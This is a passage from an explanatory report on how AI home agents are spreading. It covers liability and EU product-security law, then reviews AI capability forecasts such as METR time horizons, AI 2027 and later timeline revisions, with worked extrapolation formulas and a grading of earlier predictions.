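In the United States, much depends on state law. Since January 2026, California has barred companies and people who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The person suing still has to show who was at fault. Ordinary breakdowns can also lead to legal trouble. According to Gizmodo, Google faced a possible class action in July 2025 after failures in its Home app kept people from controlling their lights and viewing their cameras.

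Uncertainty about who is liable probably slows the spread of agents most where they could do serious damage. A company gains little from adding one more voice command but could lose a lot if an agent opens a door to a burglar, so it has good reason not to let agents open doors.

Product-security law works on a longer timetable. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which took effect in December 2024, sets these dates for connected products:

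| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report security flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The main requirements apply, including secure design and security updates |

Manufacturers will have to provide security updates for as long as they expect people to use a product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. The Act also sets stricter checks for home voice assistants, smart locks and security cameras. If the manufacturer of such a product doesn't follow recognised standards, it must have an outside body assess the product.

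This will add cost and may delay some launches or drive the cheapest brands out of Europe. In the longer term it could help agents spread, because a lock with guaranteed updates is safer to connect. Products sold before December 2027 are exempt from the main requirements unless someone substantially modifies them later. An update that turned an old speaker into an agent might count as such a modification, which would give manufacturers a reason not to add agents to old devices.

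### What a better model would change

One way to sort these factors is to ask what would happen if every assistant received a far better model tomorrow.

| Factor | Effect of a much better model |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood requests and faulty routines | Removes most of them |
| Setup that needs developer tools | Removes most of the work, if the platform permits it |
| Running cost and dependence on the cloud | Reduces both, once small models reach the same quality |
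| Prompt injection | Makes attacks rarer but leaves some |
| Telling household members apart | Improves it, with suitable microphones or cameras |
| Conflicts between household members | Little effect |
| Privacy concerns and lack of interest | Little direct effect; a more useful agent may win some people over |
| Subscription price | Depends on the company |
| Appliances without a connection | None |
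| Closed devices, withheld actions and liability | None until companies, courts or lawmakers change the rules |

People who expect rapid spread have the better case for the top of this table, because more than a third of American adults already have a speaker that could run an assistant, and a company can improve it overnight without users having to learn anything. Narayanan and Kapoor are more persuasive about most of the rest, where change first requires a purchase, a family decision or a new rule.

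The factors also affect one another. A more reliable agent would give people a reason to buy a connected thermostat when the old one fails, and agents that write good code could support more of the devices that already have an open interface. But people would also have more reason to connect a reliable agent to their email, calendars and cameras. Those connections would give an attacker more ways in and give the company another reason to keep the lock off limits to the agent.

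## What do forecasters expect, and how accurate have they been?

The best-known AI forecasts are about coding and AI research, not homes. Many start from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. A forecaster who expects the trend to continue can project future horizons using only today's horizon and its doubling time.

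### From a trend to a date

If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, its future length is:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means they succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 40 hours (a 50% horizon of 40 hours), the horizon would reach about 400 hours in a year if it doubles every 3.6 months, or about 130 hours if it doubles every seven months. After two years, it would be roughly 4,100 hours at the faster rate and 430 at the slower one.

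The same formula can give a date for a chosen horizon H:

t = d × log2(H / H0)

A horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, is 5.6 doublings away, which would take until mid-2028 at the faster pace and early 2030 at the slower one. An error in today's horizon matters less than an error in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. That would move every date by about four months at the faster pace or eight at the slower one, however far ahead the date is.

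The formula also assumes that the pace stays the same. METR fits a steady exponential because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, but a curve that later levels off looks exponential at first. Small differences in the early data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling, so the data can't rule one out or show where it would be.

Neither the 400-hour figure nor the 130-hour figure is a forecast of when households will use such agents. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them at once. Likewise, a household's 20 requests a day add up to about 7,300 short tasks a year, not one long task. An agent that can finish a ten-week software project half the time might still turn on the wrong lamp. The formula also leaves out what the agent costs, which devices a family owns and whether the platform lets the agent use them.

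### AI 2027 and its predictions for 2025

In April 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Superintelligence here means being more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. The scenario included numbers that people could check within months.

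One of the scenario's predictions was that models would score 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. In August, a commenter on tdo's thread noted that the best score was about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out. Models had made about half of the predicted gain.

The scenario's forecast of time horizons was less accurate. Another commenter pointed out that, on its curve for faster-than-exponential growth, models would complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time at the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% time horizon of a little over an hour.

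AI 2027 also predicted a score of 65% on OSWorld, the test of operating a computer through the screen. The best single model scored 43.9% on the corrected version of that test in July 2025 and 62.9% in October. On this measure, the forecast was only a few months early.

Its description of personal assistants was more accurate. It predicted that companies would sell agents that could order food or add up a budget spreadsheet, that these agents would ask before buying anything, and that they would struggle to attract many users. Alibaba's phone agent asks for confirmation before payments, and Alexa+ got stuck when David Pogue tried to order a meal. But a general description like this is easier to get right than a benchmark score by a given date.

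In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress on the measurable predictions had been about 65% of the forecast pace, so a year of predicted progress would take about 18 months. In July they raised the preliminary figure to about 75%. They also judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's result depends on how they combine the predictions. When they grouped them by category, progress came out at between 58% and 66% of the scenario's pace. When they counted each prediction separately, the average was 75% and the median was 84%, though they consider that a worse guide. By either method, progress was slower than in the scenario, but not by a huge amount. They published the misses themselves.

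*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), written in August 2025, looked back at a scenario of very fast progress in which the 50% horizon would already have reached eight hours. GPT-5 had reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later, so a forecast of eight hours by August 2025 would have been about six months too early.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

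Several later forecasts turned out too cautious. In late 2025, METR's longest published horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. In an informal poll, METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Only 12 people answered the first question and 10 the second. They were also unsure whether METR would be able to measure it, giving an average probability of about 60% that METR would still report a comparable figure.

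On 14 January 2026, Cotra made a separate forecast for the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend pointed to slightly under 20 hours, and Cotra added a few hours in case the recent, faster trend was real. By early March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra had written on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

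| Forecast | Made | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, SWE-bench Verified | April 2025 | 85% by mid-2025 | About 75% in August 2025 |
| METR staff | Late 2025 | 68% chance of passing 16 hours in 2026 | About 40 hours in November |
| METR staff | Late 2025 | 29% chance of passing 32 hours in 2026 | About 40 hours in November |
| Cotra | January 2026 | Median of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November |
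| Cotra | March 2026 | Over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November |

The Brier score is a common way to grade such probabilities. It squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The 29% answer scores (1 − 0.29)², or 0.50, which is worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would score. The 68% answer scores 0.10. One event can't show that 29% was a bad estimate, since events with that probability should happen almost a third of the time.

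Cotra's January range includes 40 hours, at its upper edge. The median was close to what the data then supported. On METR's old tasks, the time horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023. At that rate, Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours would grow to about 25 hours in a year. Two weeks after the forecast, METR's new tasks gave a doubling time of 131 days, and the same calculation gives 37 hours. This revision to the measurements explains much of why the median was too low.

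The March guess now looks too high. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon in November would grow to only a little over 50 hours by the end of December. The newest models may have longer horizons than the ones The Information named, though. Cotra had reasoned that a month-long project is easier to split into smaller pieces than an hour-long one. If so, an agent that can handle two weeks of work might manage much longer projects by dividing them among other agents.

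All of these results depend on a rough 40-hour estimate from a changed set of tasks. If that estimate is too high by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the true horizon is about 17 hours, and Cotra's January median was too high instead of too low.

### Why forecasts moved closer in November

The AI Futures Project revised its own forecasts several times in 2026. Its milestones compare AI with a company's staff. An "automated coder" is good enough that a company would sooner lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. With a "superhuman AI researcher", the company would sooner rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. These are Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts:

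| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| About the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change to METR's revised tasks, strong results from new models and a shorter estimated doubling time. Kokotajlo lowered his doubling-time estimate from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower horizon requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

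A constant doubling time of four months gives a later date than Kokotajlo's mid-2028. Going from an 80% horizon of about one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings, or 44 months. Counting from February 2026, that leads to late 2029. Progress would have to speed up to get there by mid-2028.

By August the group had lost some confidence in this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They assume that the gain over unaided speed doubles at a steady rate, so programmers who work 1.5 times as fast with AI would reach 2 times after one doubling and 3 times after the next. This avoids guessing a horizon, but it depends on knowing how much faster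 programmers really work.

The biggest change in forecasts followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use these figures to estimate that AI alone sped up progress by 1.7 times. They calculate that this puts actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although benchmark results had been behind it.

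Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They have not settled on an explanation for the miss. When they keep only the model runs that match METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. I would put more weight on the later range, because the February date comes from the model whose forecast was just badly wrong.

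Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts all assume that companies don't deliberately slow down, though the group wants them to.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reached a similar view from the same report. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

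The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his forecast. Earlier in 2026 he expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects it by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems, but in autumn 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

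Patel expects AI research to follow because companies mainly want methods that work, and software can test many of those. Mathematicians also want new concepts and theories, which current models rarely provide. Patel says the heaviest AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer. This increase in spending shows demand inside the company but doesn't measure results.

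These forecasters don't independently confirm one another, because they all rely on METR's assessment. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the assessment could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other forecasts that changed after the report, along with the views of many sceptics.

### Why others expect a longer wait

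Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in late November. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep improving itself on a fixed supply of chips and data. Kokotajlo expects each generation to use those resources more efficiently, so that years of progress happen in months. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a long feedback loop is too weak. Erdil's employer sells AI, including a home assistant, but that interest would more naturally favour a shorter forecast.

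In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but grew less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research, not whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon become expert at everything else, which may require data from outside AI companies. Tadepalli also suspects that part of Anthropic's speed-up came from having more computing power for experiments.

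The gap Naam found between forecasts and companies' own work is even wider for AI 2027. At 80% success, its original curve gives horizons 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. Impossible tasks probably can't explain a difference that large.

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving AI team, said on Patel's podcast that AI agents still lacked several abilities, including using a computer well and remembering what people told them. He thought fixing this would take about ten years. He also argued from his experience with self-driving cars that each step in reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before.

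Computer use has improved quickly since then, with the best single model's OSWorld score rising from 62.9% to 86%. Even people who expect advanced AI soon still see learning on the job as a weakness. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, calls it naive to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because models still lack basic learning abilities. A home assistant needs the same abilities to remember that "the light by the door" means the hall lamp.

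### Forecasts about homes

None of the milestones above is about a home. Some predictions come closer, but each has its own idea of success:

| Prediction | What would count as success | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027: personal assistants in mid-2025 | Companies sell agents for everyday computer tasks | How often the agents succeed |
| Erdil: AI that can beat any video game on Steam in 2027 | An agent can handle a wide range of unfamiliar software | Cost, and mistakes with real consequences |
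| Erdil: robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027 | AI can control a robot in simple physical tasks | Price, and whether families buy the robots |
| Amazon: a preview of its new Alexa within months of September 2023 | Customers can try the product | Whether it works reliably |

Erdil's prediction about games is the most relevant to connected devices, because an agent that can learn any game from the screen should also be able to learn an app that controls a lamp. Mistakes on a phone may be harder to undo than mistakes in a game, though, because the agent can't start again once it has sent a message.

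Amazon's first release came 18 months after the announcement. Like any company forecasting its own release date, Amazon had better information than outsiders, but it also had a commercial reason to be optimistic, because it would benefit if customers waited for its product instead of buying from a competitor.

A useful household forecast must specify both a level of use and a level of reliability. It might give the probability that by the end of 2028 a quarter of American households will use an agent to control devices every day, with no more than one failure a month. A survey could measure use, but measuring reliability would require records of failed requests, which the companies that run the assistants are best placed to collect.

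### What evidence would change their minds

The next few measurements should show whether the fast trend is continuing. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months leads to about 160 hours by late June 2027, while seven months leads to about 80. A result near 80 on the same tasks would count against the forecasts for 2027, but METR will need longer tasks to tell the two results apart. The November figures show no slowdown yet, but one could come because companies have rapidly increased the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, and they can't keep doing so at that rate once it takes up a large share of the total.

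Evidence on messier work would matter more for homes. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that it was unsurprising that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, and that understanding the gap would take much more work. People with long timelines would have reason to reconsider if models start to meet the standard that Hong describes for Epoch's employees, or if OpenAI's internal horizon begins to grow as fast as METR's. If coding horizons reach hundreds of hours while those results barely change, that would be a reason to reconsider short timelines.

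A similar test is possible in the home. If new models fail much less often on stored rules and in houses with dozens of devices, without special training for those tests, general progress is carrying over. If they still make errors such as scheduling the wrong lamp, a longer coding horizon is a poor guide to household use.

Even a perfect forecast of what AI can do would not predict when people will use it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect a long delay before they do. Frequent use by people who received an assistant automatically would be evidence against their view, especially if those people gave it new kinds of jobs. It would support their view if most households still used assistants mainly for timers and music after failures had become rare.
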